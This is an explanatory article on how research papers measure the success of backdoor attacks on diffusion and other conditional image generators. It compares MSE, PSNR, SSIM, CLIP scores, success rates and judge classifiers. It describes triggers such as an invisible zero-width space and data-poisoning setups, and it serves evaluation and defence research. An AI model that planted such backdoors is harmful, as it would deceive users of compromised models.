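# The lack of standard evaluation metrics for backdoor attacks on conditional image generators

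## What a backdoored image generator is, and why its success is hard to define

A conditional image generator is a machine learning model that makes an image from an input such as a text prompt, a class label or another image. Most of the generators in this field are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to form an image, using the input to guide each step. Researchers usually test on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose weights anyone can download.

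A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in such a model. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a single character, or a pattern in an image or in the starting noise. It then produces what the attacker chose, called the target. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) describe two situations that give an attacker the chance to plant a backdoor in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*. A user who cannot afford to train a large model hands the job to an outside company, or downloads a finished model from a third party and adapts it. Researchers build backdoors to find out how exposed generators are and to test defences. Both purposes require a measure of how well an attack worked, but the field has not agreed on one. Some papers report a distance between images, others a success rate, a similarity score or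 the opinion of human raters, and two papers that both report a success rate may have counted different things.

Given the prompt "A dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella", a model backdoored by Zhai and colleagues draws a dog in an umbrella, as a clean model would. If a trigger is placed before the prompt, the backdoored model draws a cat in an umbrella instead. The trigger was a zero-width space, an invisible character, so both prompts look the same to a user. Counting how often the cat appears seems like a simple way to measure the attack's success.

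### Why a label is enough for a classifier

For image classifiers, the models on which backdoor research grew up, it is easy. A classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, and the attacker wants pictures with the trigger to receive a label of the attacker's choice. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, give the usual definition of the attack success rate (ASR). Take the test images that do not belong to the target class, apply the trigger to each, and count how many the classifier then assigns to that class:

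ASR = |{x in D : f(T(x)) = y}| / |D|

Here D is the set of test images outside the target class, T is the operation that adds the trigger, f is the classifier, and y is the attacker's target label. D excludes the target class because an accurate classifier would label those images y anyway. Papers report the classifier's accuracy on clean images alongside the ASR, since users would soon notice a backdoor that made it inaccurate on those images.

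Suppose a test set holds 10,000 pictures in ten equal classes and the attacker's label is "cat". Excluding the pictures of cats leaves 9,000. If the classifier labels 8,550 of those as cats when the trigger is present, the attack success rate (ASR) is 95%. Two people may disagree about how dangerous 95% is, but they will get the same figure if they run the same model on the same pictures with the same trigger, because the classifier outputs a label that they can compare directly with the attacker's.

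A generator returns a grid of pixels instead. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 numbers, and none of them is a label. Nor is there a model answer to hold the image against. Countless pictures would satisfy the umbrella prompt, with different breeds, umbrellas and light, and each fresh draw of noise gives another. The same goes for the cat pictures that the attacker wants. To arrive at a success rate, an evaluator has to bring in something from outside the model that takes each picture and returns yes or no:

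ASR = (1/N) × Σ J(image i, target)

The sum runs over N images made from triggered inputs, and J, the judge, gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The judge can be a classifier, a threshold on a similarity score, a captioning model, a multimodal language model or a person. Every judge makes its own errors, so two papers that use different judges measure different quantities under the same name.

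Given the umbrella prompt, the generator may produce an animal with a cat's ears and a dog's muzzle, a cat beside a dog, or a cat on a sofa with no umbrella, and a judge must decide which of these count as success. A judge that looks only for a cat would pass at least two of them. The choice of test prompts matters too. Zhai and colleagues noticed that the word "puppy" in a triggered prompt produced a kitten, although their training data for the backdoor had not contained that word. An attacker would want that result, but a test set restricted to prompts with the word "dog" would miss it. The classifier definition also removes the target class, a safeguard that does not automatically carry over to generators. A judge may report cats in a clean model's output as well, so the success rate has to be compared with that baseline to show how much of it the backdoor caused.

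In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) planted backdoors in the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the rest of the generator. They wrote that the behaviour of their poisoned models "cannot be easily described by an attack success rate" and was more qualitative. Their first measure uses only the text encodings. It takes the average similarity between the encodings of triggered prompts, subtracts the average similarity between the encodings of clean prompts, and divides the result by the variance of the clean similarities. If the backdoor sends every triggered prompt to the same target, their encodings become more alike and the score rises. This suits an attack on a text encoder, but it doesn't measure whether the target appears in the generated images.

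### Five kinds of target

A classifier backdoor has only one kind of target, a wrong label. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, sorts the targets of generator backdoors into five types, and "success" means something different for each.

When the target is a *fixed image*, the generator ignores the prompt and returns one picture that the attacker chose in advance. The attack succeeds if the output matches that picture. Since there is a single correct output, it makes sense to compare pixels, for instance by the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the pixel values of two images. How close the match must be is still open. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026), a work on backdoors that survive when people merge models, counts an output as a success when its MSE to the target is below 0.05, but another paper could set a different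 threshold.

With an *added patch*, the picture still shows the dog and umbrella, but a small image covers part of it or a faint pattern covers all of it. Zhai and colleagues used patches of 128 by 128 pixels in the upper left corner. The attack succeeds if the patch is in place and the rest of the picture still follows the prompt. Comparing pixels can verify the first condition but not the second.

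With an *added object* target, the image shows what the user asked for plus something extra. In Lin and colleagues' examples, a prompt about a dog produces a dog and a zebra, or three dogs. The attack succeeds only if the extra object appears and the original remains. When the target is a number, the judge must also be able to count, and the evaluation needs a written rule for whether four dogs instead of three is a near miss or a failure.

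The cat in the umbrella example is a *replaced object*. The attack fully succeeds only if the image shows a cat and no dog. The image must also include the umbrella, at least if the attacker hopes to go unnoticed.

An *added style* keeps the content of the image and changes its look. Zhai and colleagues tried black-and-white photographs, watercolours and oil paintings. Success with a style comes in degrees. Lack of colour is easy to check, but a judge also has to decide when a soft picture with visible strokes becomes an oil painting, which is a matter of taste.

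Papers do not all sort targets into these five types. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), which is about detecting backdoors, divides targets into part of an image, an entire image and an object. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) includes attacks that make the model draw any member of a chosen class, such as any horse, and none of the five types quite fits these attacks. Struppek and colleagues distinguish between a complete hidden prompt that overrides the user's text and an attribute that the backdoor adds to that text.

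An attack's category affects whether a result counts as a success. The inventors of the hidden-prompt attack meant it to ignore the original text, so they intended the umbrella to disappear, but Lin and colleagues classify the attack as object replacement, which makes the missing umbrella a defect.

### The diagnosis of 2023

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *BAGM*, put the problem into the words that later work has taken up most directly as a research gap: the literature lacked "a well defined and effective standard" for evaluating backdoor attacks on conditional generative models. Their paper appeared in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2024. In the works they reviewed they found several measures side by side:

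- the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a distance between the feature statistics of two sets of images;
- MSE, and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squared differences;
- attack success rates and fooling rates;
- human evaluation, which they warned can be subjective or biased.

They added that "success rate" is itself a family name, which can cover captioning, similarity measures, binary detection and classification.

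The FID and MSE scores in that list don't conflict, because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues both use FID to check that the backdoored model still makes good pictures from clean inputs, not to test whether the trigger works. The important disagreement is over how to measure the attack itself.

Vice and colleagues had trouble comparing their own attack with earlier ones. They imagine a fast-food chain that pays a technology company to slip its branding into pictures whenever a prompt contains the word "burger". The user should still get a burger, but with a logo somewhere on it. Most of the attacks they wanted to compare it with were cruder and replaced the picture with unrelated content. So they built a second version of their attack for the comparison, using brands unrelated to the prompt and rare strings such as "C47" as triggers.

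They then compared five earlier works, including BadT2I (Zhai and colleagues), TrojDiff (Chen and colleagues) and BadDiffusion, which Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) introduced in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*. A sixth row of the comparison lists the second version of BAGM, with a classifier-based success rate.

| Work | Measure that Vice and colleagues list | Values they list | What the work does |
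|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | MSE to the target image | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.58 × 10⁻¹ | Backdoor in an unconditional model |
| TrojDiff | ASR, from a classification model | 0.793 to 0.996 | Backdoor in an unconditional model |
| BadT2I | ASR, from a classifier trained for each backdoor | 0.601 to 0.988 | Backdoor in a text-to-image model |
| DreamBooth | CLIP score | at most 0.803 | Personalises a generator |
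| RIATIG | R-precision | 0.9 to 1.0 | Searches for adversarial prompts |

Nobody can rank these rows because their metrics differ. A lower MSE is better, as is a higher ASR, and neither can be converted into the other. The CLIP score is a similarity computed with CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into a common space, and R-precision is a score from information retrieval.

The last two rows, DreamBooth and RIATIG, don't belong in the table if it is meant to show how inconsistently backdoor attacks are evaluated. DreamBooth adapts a generator to a handful of photographs so that a unique word in the prompt recalls their subject. The word and the subject resemble a trigger and its target, but the owner of the photographs wants the effect and nobody hides it. Vice and colleagues note that DreamBooth's inventors did not propose it as an attack. RIATIG searches for prompts that lead a generator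 to make adversarial images, and it plants nothing in the model. Neither work had any reason to measure backdoor success, so including them overstates the inconsistency.

BadT2I is the only earlier backdoor attack in the comparison that targets a conditional image generator. Zhai and colleagues point out that the other two, BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, attack unconditional diffusion models, which make images from noise without a prompt.

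All three backdoor papers use MSE, although the table lists only one measure per row. Chen and colleagues proposed different metrics for different attack goals. They used MSE when the target was a single picture, but when it was a class they used a success rate and a measure of how many outputs fall within the target class's distribution. Zhai and colleagues used MSE for patches and CLIP scores for objects and styles. They computed MSE over the patch region, while the other two papers computed it over the whole image.

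The ranges also need careful reading. The values for BadDiffusion match the half of the results in which Chou and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model with a grey box as the trigger. For models trained from scratch, the same set of results includes errors as low as 2.29 × 10⁻⁶. Both ends of the quoted range come from one target, a picture of a hat. The large error came with 5% poisoned training data, when the structural similarity (SSIM) between output and target, which is 1 for identical images, was only 0.312. The small error came with 20%, when the SSIM was 1.00 to the precision given. The range therefore includes both a backdoor that barely worked and one that copied its target almost perfectly.

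After these corrections, a real mismatch remains, because TrojDiff and BadT2I use ASR for different tests. For TrojDiff, an ASR of 0.9 means that a classifier of ordinary object classes recognised the target class in nine pictures out of ten. Chen and colleagues also ran that classifier on genuine test images of the target class from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and it recognised 90.00% of them. For BadT2I, an ASR of 0.9 would mean that a classifier trained for one particular backdoor had marked nine pictures out of ten as tampered with.

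The comparison also omits *Rickrolling the Artist*, which presented a backdoor attack on text-to-image generation a year earlier and found an ASR ill-suited to its purpose. Including it would have strengthened the case. The diagnosis holds, but Vice and colleagues' evidence for it is weaker than five rows with four different measures would suggest.

### Why each attack brings its own measure

In the three years since, researchers have extended backdoor attacks to new tasks, and several have said that the existing measures did not fit. The clearest case is *BadAction* (2026), which attacks models that generate a video while a user steers it with commands such as camera movements. After a certain sequence of movements, the video freezes and no longer responds to commands, an outcome that fits none of the five target types. Wu, Wang and colleagues write that existing metrics assume a static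 target output and cannot directly measure a failure to respond, so they instead compute the average dissimilarity (1 minus SSIM) between neighbouring frames after the trigger. They count the attack as a success if this average is at most 0.27, the lowest value among 100 videos made without the trigger. Ten volunteers also watched the videos and noted whether they froze.

The definition of success also varies by task. ControlNet is an add-on that lets an image, such as a map of edges, steer a text-to-image model. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) hide the trigger in that steering image and aim for an unsafe picture. They count an attack as successful only if an unsafe-content detector's score for the output and the output's CLIP similarity to a reference image are both above 0.7. They explain that with the detector alone, a model could succeed by producing any unsafe picture, without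 learning the one the attacker chose.

*TrojanEdit* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors in image editing, where a model changes a given picture on instruction. It measures attack success rate (ASR) with a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained to tell target images from normal edits. It also reports an "error attack rate", the share of clean inputs that produce the target.

*MixBridge* (2025) deals with image restoration, such as sharpening pictures and filling in missing parts. Its success rate is the share of outputs whose CLIP similarity to the malicious image passes a threshold. It also measures stealth by the entropy of the weights the model uses to mix its component networks. This entropy is high when no component stands out. The stealth measure applies only to models built from several such components.

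Each of these choices is sensible for its own task. A detector of unsafe content would be useless for the cat in the umbrella, as would a test for frozen frames on a single image. The attacker's aim matters as much as the task. An attacker who wants a logo to pass unnoticed has to care about the rest of the picture, but one who wants to get a forbidden image past a filter may not need to.

Differences between tasks and aims do not fully explain why metrics vary, because papers on the same task also measure success differently. Two text-to-image papers from the first half of 2026 are examples. *When LoRA Betrays*, which studies backdoors in small add-on files that adapt a generator, measures success as the share of images that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal language model, assigns to the target class. *Awakening the Hydra*, which studies several backdoors in one model, reports two success rates,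 one from human annotators who look at 100 images per model and one from CLIP similarity.

*Tuning Just Enough* (2026) defines ASR as the fraction of triggered prompts whose image satisfies the attack objective, citing Vice and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues. It measures this with a specialised detector for each objective. The two cited groups computed ASR differently from each other. One used CLIP to sort images into trigger, target or neither, and the other trained a classifier for each backdoor. The definition fits all of these methods because it doesn't specify how to judge whether an image satisfies the objective.

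Authors have written that they found older measures unsuitable. This is a plausible explanation for why no standard took hold, but it is an inference that nobody tests in these papers. Habit and convenience would produce the same pattern. Self-interest would too, because an author who picks the measure after designing the attack can pick one on which the attack does well. The papers give no evidence that anyone did so deliberately.

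Even the solution that Vice and colleagues proposed in 2023 was designed around one attack. That attack was meant to keep the burger in the image, so they included a measure that credits an image if it shows either the original subject or the target. For the umbrella prompt, this measure would credit a failed attack that produces a dog as much as a successful one that produces a cat.

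## Measuring distance to a target image with MSE and the L2 norm

A fixed image is the easiest target to evaluate, because an evaluator can subtract it from each output and measure the difference. Papers report the mean squared error (MSE), L2 norm, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) or structural similarity index (SSIM). MSE, L2 and PSNR can be converted into one another, but only with the image size and the range of pixel values, which vary from paper to paper.

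### How the measures convert

Let x be the output and y the target, each a list of D numbers. D is the height times the width times the number of colour channels, which makes 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Then:

MSE = (1/D) × Σ (x_i − y_i)²

L2 = √(Σ (x_i − y_i)²) = √(D × MSE)

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(R² / MSE)

R is the width of the pixel range, so it is 1 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB) and rises as the images get closer.

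L2 distances for images of different sizes must be converted before they can be compared, because the same MSE gives a larger L2 distance in a larger image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.02 means a typical difference per value of √0.02, or about 0.14, which is 36 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The L2 distance is then √(3,072 × 0.02), or about 7.8, for a 32 by 32 image and about 125 for a 512 by 512 image. The PSNR is 17 dB for both.

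The pixel range causes a similar problem. Many image generators work internally with values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. This doubles every difference and so multiplies the MSE by four.

| Image size | Pixel range | MSE | L2 | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 7.8 | 17 dB |
| 32 × 32 | −1 to 1 | 0.08 | 15.7 | 17 dB |
| 512 × 512 | 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 125 | 17 dB |
| 512 × 512 | −1 to 1 | 0.08 | 251 | 17 dB |

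All four rows describe the same typical error. PSNR stays constant only if the evaluator sets R to 2 for the wider range. Leaving R at 1 would give 11 dB.

SSIM does not convert into the other three. It compares the images in small windows and averages the results. For one window:

SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)]

Here μ is the mean pixel value in the window, σ² the variance, σ_xy the covariance between the two images, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. In a window with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.02, brightening every pixel by 0.14 gives an MSE of 0.02, but the SSIM is still 0.97 because the pattern is intact. Adding random noise with a variance of 0.02 instead gives the same MSE but lowers the SSIM to about 0.67.

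### From one output to an average over thousands

Backdoor research on generative models used pixel distance from the start. In *BAAAN* (2020), Salem, Sautter and colleagues attacked autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it. When the input had a coloured square in its corner, the backdoored network returned either a fixed image or the negative of the input. Their "backdoor error" is the MSE between the output and the image the attacker wanted. It was almost 0 for the fixed image. For the negatives, it was 0.0027 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.0107 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0036 on CelebA (faces).

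The negative is different for every input, but an evaluator can calculate it, so pixel distance still works. For comparison, the same network rebuilt clean faces with an MSE of 0.0031, so it produced the negatives almost as accurately.

The same work also covers generative adversarial networks (GANs), which make new images from a list of random numbers. The target for GANs was a group of classes, such as the digits 0 to 4, so any picture of a 3 would match it. Because there was no single target image to compare against, Salem and colleagues instead used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares sets of images.

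Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, trained GANs to draw an icon of a devil's face when they received one particular list of random numbers. Their "target distortion" is the squared L2 distance, summed over the whole image rather than averaged, so values for images of different sizes are not directly comparable. For the most common type of network in their tests, the largest values were 0.407 on MNIST and 2.261 on CIFAR-10, more than a fivefold difference. The errors per number are much closer, at 0.00052 for MNIST, which has 784 numbers per image, and 0.00074 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072.

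Rawat and colleagues also drew a million images from a clean MNIST generator and measured their distance from the devil's face. The nearest was at a squared distance of 1,820.4. The backdoored generator's distortion of 0.407 is hard to interpret alone, but comparing it with 1,820.4 shows that the backdoor works. The pixel values must have covered a wider range than 0 to 1, probably −1 to 1, because otherwise the squared distance over 784 pixels could not exceed 784.

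Rawat and colleagues' "expected distortion" applies the same formula to clean performance. They feed the same random numbers to the clean and the backdoored generator, so that every image has a counterpart, and average the squared distance between the two outputs. When the target was a whole collection of clothing pictures, they used FID, as Salem and colleagues had done. In their attack on StyleGAN, a large generator of human faces, they measured clean images by the mean absolute difference between pixels. They assessed the target, a stop sign, by eye and accepted it despite visible flaws because its essential features had survived.

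In the simplest of these GAN attacks, one trigger produces one output, so there is only one distance to measure. With diffusion models, the trigger is usually a pattern added to fresh random noise, and each draw of noise can produce a different picture. Chou, Chen and Ho reported MSE and SSIM averaged over many outputs for BadDiffusion and for VillanDiffusion, which extends the attack to more kinds of diffusion model.

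### Pixel measures in image restoration

Denoising and super-resolution models improve degraded images. Researchers usually compare the results with a clean original using PSNR and SSIM, and they could use the same metrics to evaluate attacks on these models.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *I2I Backdoor*, built denoising and super-resolution models that return a picture of a bug when the input contains the trigger. They measure SSIM twice, once between the restored clean input and the true original, and once between the triggered output and the bug. They then add the two values and compare triggers by the total. (For the visibility of the trigger itself they use LPIPS, a distance based on neural network features.)

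The total can hide differences that a user would notice. In one setting for the denoiser SCUNet, a patch trigger scored 0.753 on clean inputs and 0.941 on the bug, for a total of 1.69. A trigger that imitates a reflection scored 0.875 and 0.827, for a total of 1.70. Without a backdoor, the denoiser scores 0.884 on clean inputs, so the reflection trigger left normal denoising nearly intact while the patch trigger clearly harmed it, though the patch trigger produced a better bug.

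*BadRefSR* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacks super-resolution models that take a second picture as a reference for fine detail, and hides the trigger in that reference. The paper reports PSNR and SSIM for the brightness channel only, so an output with the right brightness and the wrong colours would get a perfect score. On MASA-SR, with 20% poisoned training data, a photo-filter trigger gave a PSNR of 30.76 dB and an SSIM of 0.955 on the paper's main test set. A colour-shift trigger clearly failed, with 9.35 dB and 0.064. On another model, TTSR, a white-patch trigger gave 13.35 dB and 0.104.

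An average PSNR is also hard to convert back to an average MSE, because PSNR is logarithmic. Suppose one output has an MSE of 0.0001 and another 0.1. Their PSNRs are 40 and 10 dB. The average of 25 dB corresponds to an MSE of 0.003, but the actual average MSE is 0.05, or 13 dB. Averaging decibels makes an attack with a few very good copies look better.

In *BadSR*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) attack super-resolution models with poisoned training pictures meant to survive inspection. Each picture stays within a fixed L2 distance of its original but resembles the target picture in the features that a neural network extracts. They call the attack effective if the model's outputs can mislead later steps such as classification or object detection, and a small distance to the target is not the aim. An output could mislead those steps while looking like an ordinary sharpened photograph, and its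 pixel distance to the target would then be large.

### What BackdoorDM's averages can and cannot show

The benchmark BackdoorDM has the widest set of MSE results for fixed-image backdoors. Lin and colleagues ran five attacks with a picture of a cat as the target and averaged the MSE over 10,000 images:

- VillanCond, the text-to-image version of VillanDiffusion: 0.001
- BadDiffusion: 0.02
- VillanDiffusion: 0.03
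- TrojDiff: 0.07
- InviBackdoor, which uses a trigger that is hard to see: 0.095

VillanCond is the only conditional generator among them. Its training data was also 100% poisoned, compared with 10% for the others, so its lead is weak evidence of which method is better.

Lin and colleagues' conclusion that these attacks perform well and at a similar level is generous. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacks' peak signal-to-noise ratios range from 30 dB down to 10 dB, and a blank picture could match the weaker results. A blank picture in the target's average colour has an MSE equal to the variance of the target's pixel values. For a target with a standard deviation of 0.25, the MSE is 0.0625, lower than the values for TrojDiff and InviBackdoor. This comparison is uncertain because the benchmark's description of the measure doesn't state the pixel range. On a scale from −1 to 1, the same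 blank picture would have an MSE of 0.25.

The results for different shares of poisoned training data are more striking:

| Attack | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | 0.0000263 | 0.0000045 | 0.0000031 | 0.0000025 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.0000155 | 0.0000029 | 0.0000021 | 0.0000020 |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

BadDiffusion's error falls by a factor of 760 between 10% and 30%. The average could fall this way because a blurry cat becomes sharp or because fewer outputs fail completely. Suppose that a complete failure, where the model draws something unrelated, has an MSE of 0.25 (a value assumed for illustration). If 8% of the outputs fail and the other 92% are perfect copies, the average is 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02. A model that always returns a noisy cat with an MSE of 0.02 has the same average, though an attacker would care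 greatly whether a backdoor fails about one time in twelve or always delivers a flawed copy.

On the same assumption, a single failure among 10,000 outputs adds 0.000025 to the average. The value of 0.0000263 at 30% could then come from one failure and 9,999 nearly perfect copies. In that case, the drop between 10% and 30% would mean that the backdoor had become reliable rather than its pictures sharper. BadRefSR provides some evidence of such failures in a grid of results where some triggered inputs still miss the target at low poisoning rates. It also describes the outputs as moving gradually closer to the target as the rate rises, so both changes may be happening.

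Two attacks did far worse on CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs that the benchmark uses at 256 by 256 pixels, than on CIFAR-10. With 50% poisoned data, BadDiffusion had an MSE of 0.26 and VillanDiffusion 0.35, against less than 0.000005 for both on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, both results are worse than a plain mid-grey image would get, since its MSE is at most 0.25 for any target because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle. Image size alone cannot explain the gap, since MSE already divides by the number of pixel values. Lin and colleagues suggest that the models may have needed more training.

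The sampler, the procedure that removes the noise step by step, can also change the MSE. When Lin and colleagues replaced BadDiffusion's usual sampler with a faster one called DDIM, its MSE rose from 0.02 to 0.36. VillanDiffusion's MSE rose from 0.03 to 0.14 with each of three other samplers, while TrojDiff's stayed at 0.07 with DDIM. Because the MSE depends on both the model and its sampler, a paper that names only the model reports the result incompletely.

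### Counting the outputs that come close enough

One remedy is to measure each output separately and count those that are close enough to the target. *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) does this to test a defence that finds and removes backdoors in diffusion models. For fixed-image targets, it defines the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of outputs whose MSE to the target is below 0.001, and calculates each rate from 1,000 generated images. For targets that are a class of images, it uses a classifier instead.

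The count shows how often a trigger produces the target image, which an average would not. Part of the Diff-Cleanse defence is to reconstruct the attacker's unknown trigger. On BadDiffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, its reconstructed triggers produced the target image in 90% of attempts, compared with 56% for those from an earlier method, Elijah.

But the threshold decides what counts as the target image. DiffSafeMerge, the work on merged models, sets it at 0.05, which is fifty times as high as in Diff-Cleanse. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.001 allows a typical error of about 8 steps out of 255 per value, and a threshold of 0.05 allows 57. The choice can even reverse a ranking, as the two imagined models with an average MSE of 0.02 show:

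| Model | Average MSE | ASR at 0.001 | ASR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% perfect copies, 8% complete failures | 0.02 | 92% | 92% |
| Always a noisy copy with an MSE of 0.02 | 0.02 | 0% | 100% |

A strict threshold makes sense if the attacker needs an exact copy of the target image, for instance as a hidden mark of ownership. If the aim is to show the user an offensive picture, a noisy copy may work just as well, and a success rate of 0% would understate the danger.

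With a loose threshold, outputs that do not resemble the target can count as successes. The white-patch attack on TTSR in BadRefSR had a PSNR of 13.35 dB, which corresponds to an MSE of about 0.046 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An output with that error would count as a success under a threshold of 0.05, although the attack's SSIM of 0.104 indicates that the outputs share almost no structure with the target. Before choosing a threshold, an evaluator should check how far a blank image and the clean model's outputs are from the target. With a threshold above those distances, outputs would count as successes even without a backdoor.

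The success rates in Diff-Cleanse also cast doubt on two of BackdoorDM's averages. Jiang and colleagues report a rate of 1.00 for TrojDiff with a fixed image as the target, even with reconstructed triggers. If practically every output has an MSE below 0.001, the average must be close to that or lower, yet BackdoorDM reports 0.07 at every poisoning rate and with both samplers. The two groups used different targets, and possibly different pixel ranges, but neither seems enough to explain a factor of seventy. Lin and colleagues attribute the constant value to TrojDiff adding poisoned images to the training data instead of altering existing ones. That could explain why the error does not change, but not why it is so high. A fixed difference in brightness between the outputs and the stored target would make the error both high and constant. SSIM could help check this because such a shift hardly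 affects it, but BackdoorDM uses only MSE for fixed-image targets.

When Jiang and colleagues removed the backdoor from BadDiffusion models trained on CelebA-HQ faces, the success rate fell by 1.00, the largest fall possible, so nearly every output must have matched the target before the removal. The attack can evidently work at that image size, which supports the suggestion that the benchmark's models had too little training.

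### Where there is a picture to subtract

Pixel distance is a valid measure of attack success when the evaluator knows exactly which pixels should appear. This is true for a fixed target image and for a target that can be calculated from the input, such as the negatives in BAAAN.

MSE also works for an added patch, as long as the evaluator compares only the region where the patch belongs. A patch of 128 by 128 pixels covers one sixteenth of a 512 by 512 image. If a badly wrong patch has an MSE of 0.16 in its own region and the rest of the image adds no error, the MSE over the whole image is only 0.01. In practice the rest does add error, because there is no correct version to compare it with. For patches in a corner, Lin and colleagues report an MSE of 0.0087 for BadT2I and 0.2353 for another attack, BiBadDiff, a gap wide enough to distinguish a patch that is present from one that is mostly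 absent. A faint pattern spread over the whole image is harder to measure, because the evaluator would need to know how the image looked without it.

The condition fails for a replaced object, such as the cat in the umbrella. An evaluator might get around this by giving the clean model the prompt "A cat sits in an opened overturned umbrella", starting it from the same noise as the backdoored model, and comparing the two pictures. Lin and colleagues describe the training of many backdoors as reducing the squared difference between the backdoored model's output and the clean model's output for the target prompt.

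This works for training because it pulls the model towards one acceptable answer, but it is too narrow as a test. A backdoored model that draws a ginger cat where the clean model draws a grey one has succeeded, but it gets a large error. A change in position alone can also produce a large error. If a chessboard pattern with squares one pixel wide moves sideways by one pixel, every black pixel becomes white and every white one black, and the MSE reaches its maximum of 1. A plain mid-grey image would score 0.25. Similarly, a picture that still shows the dog but matches the reference in background and lighting could have a lower error than a picture that correctly shows a cat.

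Styles have the same problem, though black-and-white photography is a partial exception. An evaluator can check for it without a target image by testing whether each pixel's red, green and blue values are equal. No such rule exists for oil paintings. Two oil paintings of the same dog can differ in every pixel, and each may be closer to a photograph than to the other painting. For objects and styles, BackdoorDM therefore uses CLIP scores and success rates instead of MSE. Both depend on a model's ability to recognise what is in the picture.

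## Attack success rate and the judge that decides it

An attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful, and different papers use different judges. Most use another machine learning model, and some use people. When the target is a fixed image, the judge can also be a threshold on the MSE.

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false-positive rate is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Overall accuracy combines missed successes and false positives into one figure.

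### Classifiers trained for the experiment

Zhai and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each target of BadT2I. For the patch, they trained a network on 10,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday scenes, adding the patch to make positive examples. For the attack that turns a dog into a cat, they trained a larger network on COCO photographs that contained one animal or the other. For styles, they trained on pictures that the clean Stable Diffusion model generated from ordinary captions and from captions with the style added. The patch and style classifiers were over 95% accurate and the object classifiers over 90%.

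This method works for any target that someone can collect examples of. Lin and colleagues object that it is slow and inflexible, because every new target needs a new classifier. A more serious weakness is that the generated pictures may not resemble the training examples. A picture may show both a dog and a cat, neither animal, or a mixture of the two. A classifier trained on separate photographs of dogs and cats will still label the picture as one or the other, and its 90% accuracy does not apply to such pictures.

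The style classifiers were trained on generated pictures, which are closer to what they later classified, but the labels came from the prompts. If Stable Diffusion did not follow the words "oil painting" in a prompt, the picture still entered the training set labeled as an oil painting.

With these classifiers, Zhai and colleagues found success rates of 88.5% to 98.8% for patches, 65.8% and 73.0% for objects, and 60.1% to 75.7% for styles. They concluded that text-to-image models are more vulnerable to patch backdoors than to the other two kinds. They are probably right, since a patch is simple to learn, but the size of the gap is uncertain because each rate comes from a different classifier.

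For TrojDiff, Chen and colleagues used classifiers that sort images into all of a dataset's classes. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, was 93.36% accurate. Another, which sorted faces into eight classes based on heavy makeup, an open mouth and a smile, was only 80.24% accurate. For attacks whose target was a handwritten 8, they trained a classifier on handwritten digits, and it was 99.56% accurate.

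None of these classifiers has a "none of the above" class. If an attack on a generator of small photographs fails and the output shows a truck, the digit network will still classify it as a digit, sometimes as an 8. The 99.56% figure comes from tests on genuine digits, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

ASR should also be compared with how often a clean model produces the target. A clean CIFAR-10 generator should draw a horse in about a tenth of its pictures, because horses make up a tenth of the training data, so an ASR of 10% for the target "horse" would be no evidence of a backdoor. Chen and colleagues measured an ASR of 0% early in the training of one backdoor, which suggests that the triggered outputs at that stage were not ordinary pictures.

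### Models with a ready-made set of labels

An evaluator can download a judge instead of training one. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that edits a small part of a text-to-image model's weights in under a second, and reports success rates of up to 100%. According to Lin and colleagues, the judge used in *EvilEdit* was a vision transformer (ViT), a type of image classifier that processes a picture as a grid of small squares.

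BackdoorDM includes the same kind of judge. Its ViT sorts images into the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Lin and colleagues list every ImageNet label that fits the target, such as all the cat breeds for a cat, and count an image as a success if the ViT assigns it one of those labels. Anyone can download the same weights and repeat the test.

The ViT gives one label to the whole picture. ImageNet has a class for umbrellas, so a correctly generated cat in an umbrella may be labelled "umbrella" and count as a failure. The usual list of 1,000 classes is also uneven, with more than a hundred breeds of dog but only five kinds of domestic cat. Lin and colleagues criticise this mismatch between ImageNet's labels and the targets of backdoors. Some targets, such as a watercolour style or a group of exactly three dogs, have no label at all.

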